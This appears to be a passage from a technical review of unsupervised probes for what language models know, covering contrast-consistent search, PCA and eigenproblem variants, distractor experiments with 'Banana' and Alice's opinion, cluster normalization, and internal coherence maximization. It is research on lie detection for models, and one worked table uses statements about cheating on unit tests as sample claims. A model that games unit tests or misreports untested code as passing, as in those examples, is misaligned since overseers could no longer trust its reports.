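When many labellings fit equally well, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others. Farquhar and colleagues say that the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the choice of model could affect it. They know of no robust argument that any of these favors truth.

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on very few contrast pairs and found that it often did well, sometimes even with a single pair, though the results varied a lot between datasets. A single pair can't rule out any labelling of the other questions, so this success depends heavily on inductive bias. When a probe trained on one pair succeeds, it must be because truth accounts for much of the difference between the two texts.

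Schouten and Bloem measured part of this bias on movie reviews in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They computed the cosine similarity between each probe's direction and the direction along which the activations vary most. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually score close to 0. Probes trained with only the confidence loss averaged more than 0.5, while those trained with only the consistency loss had almost no component along the directions of greatest variation. Probes trained with both losses were in between.

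The 2023 post looked for multiple low-loss probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J by training 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with weights perpendicular to those of all the earlier probes. Average accuracy fell only slightly. For probes trained on all the datasets together, the second UnifiedQA probe was 91% accurate, compared with 92% for the first. The post concluded that models have many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to a model's beliefs.

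Burns replied that the probes might not differ in any way that matters. When two groups of points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many different boundaries sort them identically. The accuracy figures partly support him, since two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. But this limit applies only to questions with known answers, and the 20 probes could disagree much more often on questions that nobody can answer.

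The post also removed one direction from the activations, the one that runs from the average false text to the average true text. Both CCS and probes trained with labels then dropped to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But a commenter built artificial data with two separate features that each predicted the label. Removing the same kind of direction from that data also left a linear classifier with no useful information, so the test can't distinguish one feature from two.

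### Contrast pairs without the CCS loss

Replacing the loss is another way to find out what it contributes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two halves of each pair and answered "yes" wherever a difference had a positive value along that direction. If four questions have centered activations of 1, −1, 1, −1 for the "yes" texts and −1, 1, −1, 1 for the "no" texts, the differences are 2, −2, 2 and −2, and their signs give the answers. Burns and colleagues also searched for a direction along which the differences form two clumps. Neither method has a loss that refers to probabilities or negation, and both have the same sign problem as CCS.

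Scott Emmons drew attention to these results in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (2023). He quotes average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 69.2% for the top principal component and 69.8% for the search for clumps, so the two simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. He concludes that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance. Another version of the paper by Burns and colleagues gives the simpler methods slightly higher accuracies, 70.1% and 70.2%.

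These percentages make the methods look a little closer than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. The top component's gain over guessing is 91% of CCS's on the figures Emmons quotes, or 95% on the other version's. The averages also hide differences between models. In the second version, the top component beats CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% to 62.1%) but is about three points worse on both T5 and UnifiedQA. On T0, which is not in the average, the top component gets 65.3% and CCS gets 77.6%.

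CCS has a constant b that the simpler methods lack, and Emmons suggests that b may explain CCS's remaining advantage. Because b cancels when CCS compares the two halves of a pair, it can't move the cutoff between "yes" and "no". It could affect the answers only by changing which weights CCS learns.

Emmons also explains why such different methods give similar results, crediting Nora Belrose with the derivation. Let X be the score of a "yes" text along some direction, and Y the score of the matching "no" text. After centering, the scores average zero, and the variance of the differences is:

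Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, much as the confidence loss is low when probabilities are extreme. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires. The direction with the largest variance therefore tends to give scores that are both confident and consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better in most of the layers they tried on their largest model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and that the accuracy of both methods varied less between random starts. K-means divides points into two groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearer of two centers and moving each center to the average of its group. They also counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes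 independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every combination of model and dataset, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

PCA on the differences has no explicit consistency rule, but the −2E[XY] term still rewards consistency. Farquhar and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their case when they say PCA "ignores" the consistency condition "entirely" and take the agreement between the methods as evidence that the condition does little. The agreement is better evidence that both methods look for large differences between the halves of a pair, and it doesn't show what would happen if the largest difference were inconsistent.

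### Contrast-consistent search as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem tested such cases in November 2025. They argue that consistency should be measured relative to how much the activations vary. The confidence loss does this only roughly, because it favors directions with a lot of variation even when the desired feature is smaller.

Their method first adds the centered activations of the two halves of each pair. A feature that flips between the halves cancels in the sum, while one that they share is doubled. It then looks for the direction along which the sums vary least compared with the activations themselves. With X₊ as a table that has one row of activations for each "yes" text, X₋ as the same for the "no" texts, and C = X₊ + X₋, the equation is:

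(CᵀC − X₊ᵀX₊ − X₋ᵀX₋) n = λn

The part in brackets is a matrix. A direction n that solves the equation is called an eigenvector, and the matrix simply multiplies it by a number λ, its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length one, λ equals twice the sum of the products of the "yes" and "no" scores, so the lowest eigenvalue belongs to the direction along which the two halves of a pair are most strongly opposed. Of the three terms in Emmons's formula, the eigenproblem keeps only −2E[XY].

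The table compares this with PCA for three made-up features and four questions whose right answers are yes, no, yes and no.

| Feature | "Yes" texts | "No" texts | Variance of differences (PCA picks the highest) | λ (eigenproblem picks the lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, opposite on the two halves | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 | −8 |
| Topic, the same on both halves | 2, −2, −2, 2 | 2, −2, −2, 2 | 0 | 32 |
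| Something that varies only in "yes" texts | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 |

PCA picks the third feature, which is large but not consistent. The eigenproblem picks truth.

Schouten and Bloem compared both methods with their 30 CCS runs on each of the nine datasets, using activations from the answer and from the period after it.

| Dataset and token | CCS (lowest, median, highest) | Top component | Eigenproblem |
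|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, period | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56% | 93% |
| City locations, period | 98%, 98%, 99% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews, period | 92%, 93%, 93% | 53% | 93% |
| EntailmentBank, period | 48%, 93%, 94% | 86% | 89% |
| SNLI, answer | 49%, 86%, 90% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA, answer | 51%, 55%, 68% | 54% | 53% |
| RTE, answer | 46%, 50%, 61% | 49% | 50% |

The first three rows qualify the claim that the accuracy comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs. In these rows, PCA was close to chance, while CCS and the eigenproblem were more than 90% accurate. The differences contained the information in a later principal component. For Amazon reviews, the second component was 92% accurate, and for comparisons, the fourth was 94% accurate. The consistency rule greatly improved accuracy in these cases, but it was hardly needed on the answer token, where all the methods had similar accuracy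 on these three datasets.

The eigenproblem has an exact solution, so the same data always gives the same probe. Where CCS was reliable, the eigenproblem matched its accuracy almost exactly. Where CCS was unstable, the eigenproblem's accuracy usually fell between the worst and best of the 30 CCS runs. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), had earlier built a loss from the same sums and differences. At one setting it gave a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS, and at a better setting it seemed to reach higher accuracy on test questions.

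The eigenvalues also suggest why CCS is unstable. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is far from the rest, so a single feature is much more contrast-consistent than any other. On datasets such as SNLI, several eigenvalues are similar in size, so training from different random starts can find different features that each satisfy the loss reasonably well. These are also the datasets on which accuracy depends on the random start.

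COPA, whose questions ask which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another, is a clear example. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the highest and lowest scores along the top eigenvector and found that the scores tracked how bad the event was. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the ending "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2, and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. Whether the first choice is the worse event is a yes-or-no feature of the question, like h in the first theorem, and nobody had planted it in the dataset. The second eigenvector predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

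Even in carefully built pairs, several features can flip between the two statements. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, affirming or denying that it lies in the correct country or in a wrong one. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true with any negation removed, and the third tracked whether it contained a negation.

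The eigenvalues can therefore indicate that a dataset contains more than one candidate, which the CCS loss doesn't reveal, but they don't show which candidate is truth. On COPA, establishing that the second eigenvector was the better one required the reference answers.

### The parallel with disentangled features

Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems to a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who found that learning from unlabelled data alone seemingly can't identify a disentangled representation. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's size or the brightness of the lighting in a picture.

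Rotation gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose size and brightness are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A model that describes every picture by these two new quantities can reproduce the data just as well as one that uses size and brightness. More unlabelled pictures would not help choose between the models, although only one of them uses the quantities that a person would name.

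The objectives for disentangled features and for CCS both stay the same under a change that alters the meaning of the answer. For disentangled features, that change is a rotation, and for CCS, it's replacing p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions. The parallel is weaker for a linear probe on a model's fixed activations, because the probe can't make every such change and truth may be the most salient feature it can reach, depending on the model and the dataset. *Still no lie detector for language models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, also argues that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

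Labels would settle which feature a probe should follow, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for producing the right ones. Those labels would have to record what the model knows, which may differ from what people know or from what they believe the model knows.

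## Experiments in which a prominent feature displaces the truth

The theorems about the CCS loss show that a probe can have low loss while detecting something other than truth, but not that training would find such a probe. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature to the prompts in datasets that Burns and colleagues had used, then checked which of the two features the probes detected.

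Farquhar and colleagues used three Google models: T5-11B (11 billion weights), FLAN-T5-XXL (the same model further trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla (70 billion weights). They ran CCS, PCA and k-means on each model with 50 random seeds. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, while Farquhar and colleagues report every run. Reporting every run would make CCS look worse than it is in practice if the lowest-loss run were usually the truthful one, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

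### A random word at the end of the prompt

The standard prompt shows a movie review and then states that its sentiment is positive in one half of the contrast pair and negative in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" after this statement for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, using the same word in both halves of a pair. They then measured how often the probes' answers matched the review's sentiment and how often they matched the added word.

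On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the added word, but with it accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead. CCS results varied with the random seed, and many of its probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

The added word did much less harm on DBpedia, a dataset of texts classified by topic. There, the right answer accounted for the most variation in Chinchilla's activations, and the added word came second. PCA and k-means still did well, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. The result seems to depend on which feature varies more. The added word also had less effect on FLAN-T5 than on the other models, though some CCS probes on that model still found the word.

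### How a word that both halves share can mislead a probe

Both halves of a pair contain the same added word, so the CCS probes must have learned the combination of that word and the label, as in the proof of the first theorem. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations represent the combination separately from the word and the label.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) set out to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah, a coauthor of Farquhar's, that language models often represent the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present) even without an obvious use for it. Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A model has no apparent reason to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in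 a text, but linear probes on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 could detect this. The probes were perfectly or nearly perfectly accurate for every XOR Marks tried. They also worked after Marks centered the statements with and without "not" separately, as CCS does with "yes" and "no". Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

This may not be true of every model. A reader who tried a similar combination on another model got at most 75% accuracy. A probe can reach that by getting three of the four cases right, even if the model has no separate representation of the combination.

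In Marks's data, the combinations were much weaker than the features they came from. "Not" was on the first principal component and "Alice" on the third, while their combination only started to appear around the sixth. A weak combination can still mislead an unsupervised probe, because comparing the two halves cancels the "Banana" feature and centering removes the "positive" feature, which may leave their combination as the largest remaining feature.

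The table shows made-up values for four reviews. Each cell gives the value for the text ending in "positive", then the value for the text ending in "negative".

| Review | Added word | The word alone | The word combined with the label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 5, 5 | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Positive | Shed | 0, 0 | −3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Negative | Banana | 5, 5 | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
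| Negative | Shed | 0, 0 | −3, 3 | −1, 1 |

The differences between the halves are all 0 for the word alone, 6, −6, 6 and −6 for the combination, and 2, 2, −2 and −2 for truth. Centering does not change them. PCA picks the combination because its differences have a variance of 36, compared with 4 for truth. The eigenproblem of Schouten and Bloem would also pick the combination, with an eigenvalue of −72 compared with −8 for truth, because the combination is just as consistent as truth and its differences are three times as large.

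Assuming that models lack such combinations doesn't fix this, because truth is one of them. A statement that a review is positive or negative is true exactly when its last word matches the review's sentiment. If models didn't represent combinations with the last word, there would be nothing for CCS to find.

### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely have random words at the end, so Farquhar and colleagues made their second prompt more natural. It describes Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. The review is followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thinks it is positive or that she thinks it is negative. Next is a question about the reader's own view, which one half of the contrast pair answers with "positive" and the other with "negative".

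On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. Since her opinion was random, a probe that matches her opinion perfectly is right about the sentiment only half the time. CCS results no longer varied much between seeds, so choosing among seeds would not have helped. The problem occurred at every layer tested.

One mention of Alice's view was also enough to mislead the methods on T5-11B. Misleading them on FLAN-T5 took more repetition, so the main experiment mentions her view five times. Even then, only some CCS probes matched her view. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made FLAN-T5 more robust.

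They also point out in a footnote that the probes may not track Alice's opinion at all. In each text, the word "positive" or "negative" appears once as her view and once as the answer. A probe that only checks whether the two words match would give the same results as one that tracks what she believes. The experiment does show that the probes found something other than sentiment, but it is weaker evidence that a probe can pick up a simulated character's beliefs. Picking up such beliefs would be a more serious problem, because they could be as consistent as the model's own.

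### Alice's unstated opinion

The third experiment avoids this ambiguity because the prompt never gives Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task is to choose which of two topics a DBpedia text is about. The prompt first gives three worked examples in which Alice answers. In the control version, she gets all three right. In the modified version, she gets the two examples about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. The same introduction precedes every question, so no added word distinguishes one question from another.

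Half of the test questions were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which of a probe's two groups meant "right". If they had used all the questions, a probe that always matched Alice would have been right half the time with either choice, which could have hidden which half it got wrong. With their method, such a probe scores near 100% on other topics and near 0% on companies.

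Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this. The rest chose the right topic for companies as well. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, though a plot of the top three principal components also showed a split between companies and other topics.

The result did not appear on the two smaller models. FLAN-T5 was accurate with both prompts. On T5-11B, CCS did poorly even with the control prompt. It was about 60% accurate on topics other than companies and much better on companies, apparently because the probes had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

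*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and colleagues, also could not reproduce this result on any of three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, most CCS probes were accurate on companies and none scored close to 0%. With the modified prompt, the top principal component was 100% accurate on companies. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely explanation, since Chinchilla is about ten times larger and may represent Alice's bias more strongly.

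Their results with direct prompting make this a partial success for unsupervised probes. When they took the answer that Mistral-7B rated more likely, its accuracy on companies fell from 96% with the control prompt to 39% with the modified one. Llama 3 8B fell from 97% to 17%. The models were predicting what Alice would say, and doing it fairly well, but PCA could still find the right topic in Mistral's activations without labels. This shows that activations can be more accurate than outputs, and shows it more clearly than the misleading prefix experiment of Burns and colleagues.

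### Three ordinary ways to word a prompt

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and tested three prompts that asked whether a given answer was true or false. The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and the request. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. The researchers copied this text from the original TruthfulQA paper so that the prompts would be ones people might use.

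On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on FLAN-T5, and most methods were near chance on T5-11B.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the prompt's wording shouldn't matter if the methods detect what a model knows. This seems too strong, since Burns and colleagues expected CCS to work only if the model judges the statement while processing it, and an instruction to avoid myths might make that more likely. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues could tell which prompt worked best only because TruthfulQA has reference answers. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would have to choose a prompt without knowing which one elicits the truth.

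Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied too much for them to draw a conclusion, and they thought many of its questions were ambiguous, so they mainly used CommonClaim, another dataset of true and misleading claims.

| Method on CommonClaim | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

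The linear probes' constant 81% accuracy suggests that the wording changed how prominent the right answers were more than whether a linear probe could read them. Laurito and colleagues instead interpret the results as a sign that the knowledge itself takes a different form under different prompts. The figures also fit that view, because probes trained separately for each prompt could reach the same accuracy by reading different features.

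### Why the probe trained with labels is unaffected

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the right answers in each experiment, and it did well throughout, even though the activations it used contained the distractors too. "Banana" was equally common among positive and negative reviews, so giving weight to the added word would only have made the probe's answers worse. Without labels to specify which feature to look for, an unsupervised method has to rely on prominence.

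If a probe trained with labels can recover the sentiment, then the activations still contain it, and the unsupervised methods fail because another feature is more prominent. The evidence for this from the 2023 experiments is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy reported for the labelled probe was measured on its own training data. A linear probe can have enough weights to fit almost any labelling, so this accuracy could be high even if the activations contained nothing useful. The plots are better evidence, because they show that Chinchilla's activations for the movie reviews split mainly by the added word but also, less clearly, by sentiment.

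Laurito and colleagues provide the missing check by training on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%. On Mistral-7B, the probe trained with labels reached 94% accuracy when the prompts contained random words and 85% when they contained Alice's stated opinion, while CCS averaged 53% and 56% on the same prompts.

### Cluster normalization

The main repair that researchers have proposed is cluster normalization, which Laurito and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends the centering step of CCS. In the Banana experiment, the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts depends on the added word, so centering the whole dataset at once can't remove it. Cluster normalization has three steps:

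1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair, and group the pairs by these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
2. Within each group, center and rescale the "positive" texts, and do the same separately for the "negative" texts.
3. Train CCS or run PCA on the result.

In the table of made-up values, averaging the halves gives 0 everywhere for the combination and for truth, but 5 or 0 for the word alone. The algorithm therefore groups the reviews by word without any information about their truth. Within the Banana group, the combination is 3 in both "positive" texts and −3 in both "negative" texts, so centering makes all four values 0. Truth is 1 and −1 in the "positive" texts, which average 0, so centering does not change it. Centering has the same effect in the Shed group, and truth is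 the only one of the three features that still differs between the halves.

Laurito and colleagues cluster only the training data, so the resulting probe can also be used on new questions that don't belong to any of the groups. On Mistral-7B, they got these accuracies on sentiment:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centering | Cluster normalization | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
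| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

In the experiment with random words, cluster normalization closed 59% of the gap between CCS and the probe trained with labels, and 70% of the gap for PCA. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it closed 72% of the gap for CCS but almost none for PCA. It usually helped on the five other models too, though by less in the Alice experiment, where it made results worse for Microsoft's Phi-2.

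The Alice figures also don't show clearly what the method fixed. Only a few of Mistral's CCS probes with ordinary centering tracked her opinion, even though most of them classified sentiment at chance level. Probes on the other models tracked her opinion more often, but still less often than probes on the models Farquhar and colleagues tested.

Cluster normalization needs a mixture of right answers in every group, whereas ordinary centering needs one only in the dataset as a whole. If all the Banana reviews were positive, cluster normalization would remove the information about truth from that group along with the distraction, and nobody can check for this without labels. The method also assumes that the average of a pair's two halves contains no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

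It also leaves in place two kinds of distracting features. One kind combines the added word with truth, such as a feature that is high for true Banana texts and false Shed texts. This feature averages to zero within each group, just as truth does, and a probe that learned it would be right about every Banana review and wrong about every Shed review. The other kind already has opposite values in the two halves of a pair. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem found that the leading feature was how bad the event in each ending was. Averaging a bad ending with a good one hides that feature from the clustering algorithm, just as it hides truth.

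Cluster normalization did not solve the prompt-wording problem. CCS and PCA accuracies on CommonClaim changed by at most one percentage point, and the default prompt was still the worst. Laurito and colleagues expected this, because those prompts contain no distracting feature to remove. They say their method can't separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know. Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on some of their data, which included features such as agreement with a character's opinion, and reported that it did not change their conclusions about how hard these distractions are to overcome.

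## Internal coherence maximization, its scoring rule and search

The CCS loss accepts any yes-or-no labelling of the questions that a probe can express, even one with no pattern. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is meant to exclude patternless labellings. It searches for labels that a language model can infer from one another, then uses them to train or prompt the model. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, released the method in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, is a co-author.

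ICM uses only the probabilities that a base model gives to the words "True" and "False" at the end of a text, not the model's activations. Every example must therefore be written as a claim. For a math problem, the text contains the question, a worked solution and the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word. For a choice between two chatbot responses, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

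Using words as labels also partly solves CCS's sign problem, because the base model has already learned how people use "True" and "False". If every true claim were labeled "False" and every false one "True", the model would have to infer the inverted meanings from the examples, which would probably make the labels harder to predict.

### Mutual predictability

A base model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt contains twenty claims about arithmetic, each followed by "True" or "False", the model will tend to label the twenty-first in the same way. ICM uses this ability to score a set of labels. It removes one label, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the removed label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

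P(D) = Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

Here D is the labelled dataset, xᵢ is the text of example i, yᵢ is its label, and θ is the base model. The highest possible score is 0, reached when the model gives every label a probability of 1. Four labels with a probability of 0.9 each give a total of −0.42, and four with 0.5 each give −2.77.

Random labels score badly because the model can't predict a missing label from the other examples. The scoring rule therefore excludes most of the labellings that Farquhar and colleagues showed to have zero CCS loss. But a labelling can still score well if it follows some other concept the model can pick up from examples, such as whether a claim mentions an animal or whether most people would agree with it.

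The idea of labelling all the inputs together is slightly older than ICM. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, contrasted it with ordinary prompting, which predicts each input independently. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain how ICM's sum relates to the probability of the whole set of labels. To compute that probability, the model predicts the first label without seeing any others, then each later label given the ones before it. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, so any two labels can affect each other's predictions.

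The probability of a whole set of labels and ICM's mutual predictability can disagree. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to two claims both being true and 0.1 to both being false. The probability of the whole set favors "True, True", but in ICM's sum "True, True" and "False, False" both score 0, because each label is certain given the other. Real labels are rarely so tightly linked, but the example shows that mutual predictability measures how well labels support one another and may not reflect how plausible they were to begin with. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry, raised by some philosophers, about beliefs that justify each other in a circle.

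### Contradictions and the combined score

Mutual predictability also has a useless solution. If every example has the label "True", the model can easily guess the next one. ICM therefore counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The function c is 1 if the labels of examples i and j contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues used two simple rules: two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and a preference can't run both ways. The full score combines the two parts:

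U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They based the choice on the speed of the search, which didn't require reference answers.

The revised paper illustrates the score with four statements about honesty and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The labels false, true, false, true score well because they don't contradict each other and the model can infer them from one another. The table works through a similar case with made-up statements and probabilities. Statement 1 is that it's honest to write code that recognizes the unit tests and prints the expected answers, and statement 2 is that this is dishonest. Statement 3 is that it's honest to claim untested code passed its unit tests, and statement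 4 is that this is dishonest.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first three rows contain no contradictions, so the logical rules can't distinguish them, but mutual predictability can. The second row inverts the meaning of "honest", and in the third, one kind of cheating counts as honest and the other doesn't, which fits no common idea of honesty.

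The all-true labelling in the last row is a problem because it has the best score despite containing two contradictory pairs. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, but this subtracts only 2 points per pair, while α multiplies every change in P(D) by 50. A contradiction therefore reduces the score by about as much as lowering the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.48. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them in a separate step.

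### The search

A thousand examples have 2^1000 possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM looks for a good one by adding or changing labels a little at a time:

1. Pick about eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that share a rule with a labelled one get about 100 times the usual weight in this draw.
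3. Give the example whichever label the model rates more probable, with the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent way to label that pair and choose the one with the highest U(D).
5. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep the change only some of the time.
6. Go back to step 2.

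Starting the search with eight labels is a compromise. With no labels, the model doesn't understand the task and labels almost at random. When Wen and colleagues started with a random label on every example, or with the model's guesses made without examples, the search often got stuck in a bad solution.

Doing step 4 before step 5 helps ICM keep a correct label when earlier labels are wrong. Suppose the search has wrongly labelled one answer to a question "True" and now labels the right answer "True". The two labels contradict each other, so if ICM scored the set immediately, it might reject the new one. Resolving the contradiction first gives ICM a chance to change the old label.

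Step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, ICM keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T). T is a temperature that falls with the number of steps n:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n))

At a high temperature, the search often accepts a worse set of labels, which lets it leave a poor starting point. It becomes more selective as the temperature falls. In practice, the temperature never reaches its minimum of 0.01, since it is still above 1 after 8,000 steps.

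Each new label adds a negative number to P(D), so the score rises only if the new example makes the other labels easier to predict by more than that amount. A label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 50 × 0.105, or about 5.3 points. If nothing offsets that drop, ICM keeps the label 59% of the time at the first step, 5% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. A label with a probability of 0.6 lowers the score by 25.5 points and, without an offset, is almost never kept after the first few steps. The search therefore favors examples that the model is sure about or that help it predict the other labels.

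Wen and colleagues report that ICM needed 2.0 to 3.9 steps per label, depending on the dataset. The first version of their paper described these steps as runs of the model, and the revision calls them iterations. An iteration takes far more compute than a single run because it recomputes the predictability of every label collected so far, so total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-weight model and four high-end Nvidia chips.

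### A variant for large datasets

All the labelled examples also have to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, which is impossible when each example contains two long chatbot responses. Wen and colleagues therefore designed a second version that replaces in-context learning with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

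The second version starts by labelling every example with the base model. Within each group of examples that a logical rule connects, it keeps the label the model is most confident about and adjusts the others to agree with it. It then splits the data into several parts and fine-tunes one copy of the model for each part, using only the labels from the other parts. Each copy relabels the part it wasn't trained on. The method adjusts the new labels in the same way, merges them, trains the model on them and starts again.

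Training on the other parts approximates predicting each label from all the rest, so the aim is still mutual predictability. But this version never computes U(D) and has no random start or temperature. It starts with the model's own guesses for every example, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way. Results from one version are therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

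### Accuracy on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the one with 70 billion for the rest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model judged whether a worked solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged whether an answer was true, and on Alpaca, which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written.

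The table gives the test accuracy after training or prompting with labels from different sources. The third column uses golden labels for every task except Alpaca, where it uses the dataset's own human labels, with one person's opinion per example.

| Task | ICM | Golden or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
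| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not listed |

ICM came within about one percentage point of golden labels on the three tasks that had them. On the author gender task, it did much better than the human annotators, who were right about 60% of the time. ICM also beat labels from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI chat model trained on many human ratings. For these labels, Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o's majority answer from ten attempts at each question.

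ICM's developers at first thought their results seemed too good. To make sure no reference answers had leaked into training, they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them repeated the experiment with separate code on a Claude model. Shrivastava and colleagues later had trouble reproducing the results and suspect that ICM's consistency rule gave away some TruthfulQA answers.

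The golden labels also have limits. On GSM8K, Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the intermediate steps of each solution, so a model partly determined which solutions counted as correct. On Alpaca, the 68.0% is measured against individual human opinions, so the table doesn't show how close it is to the best that good labels could achieve.

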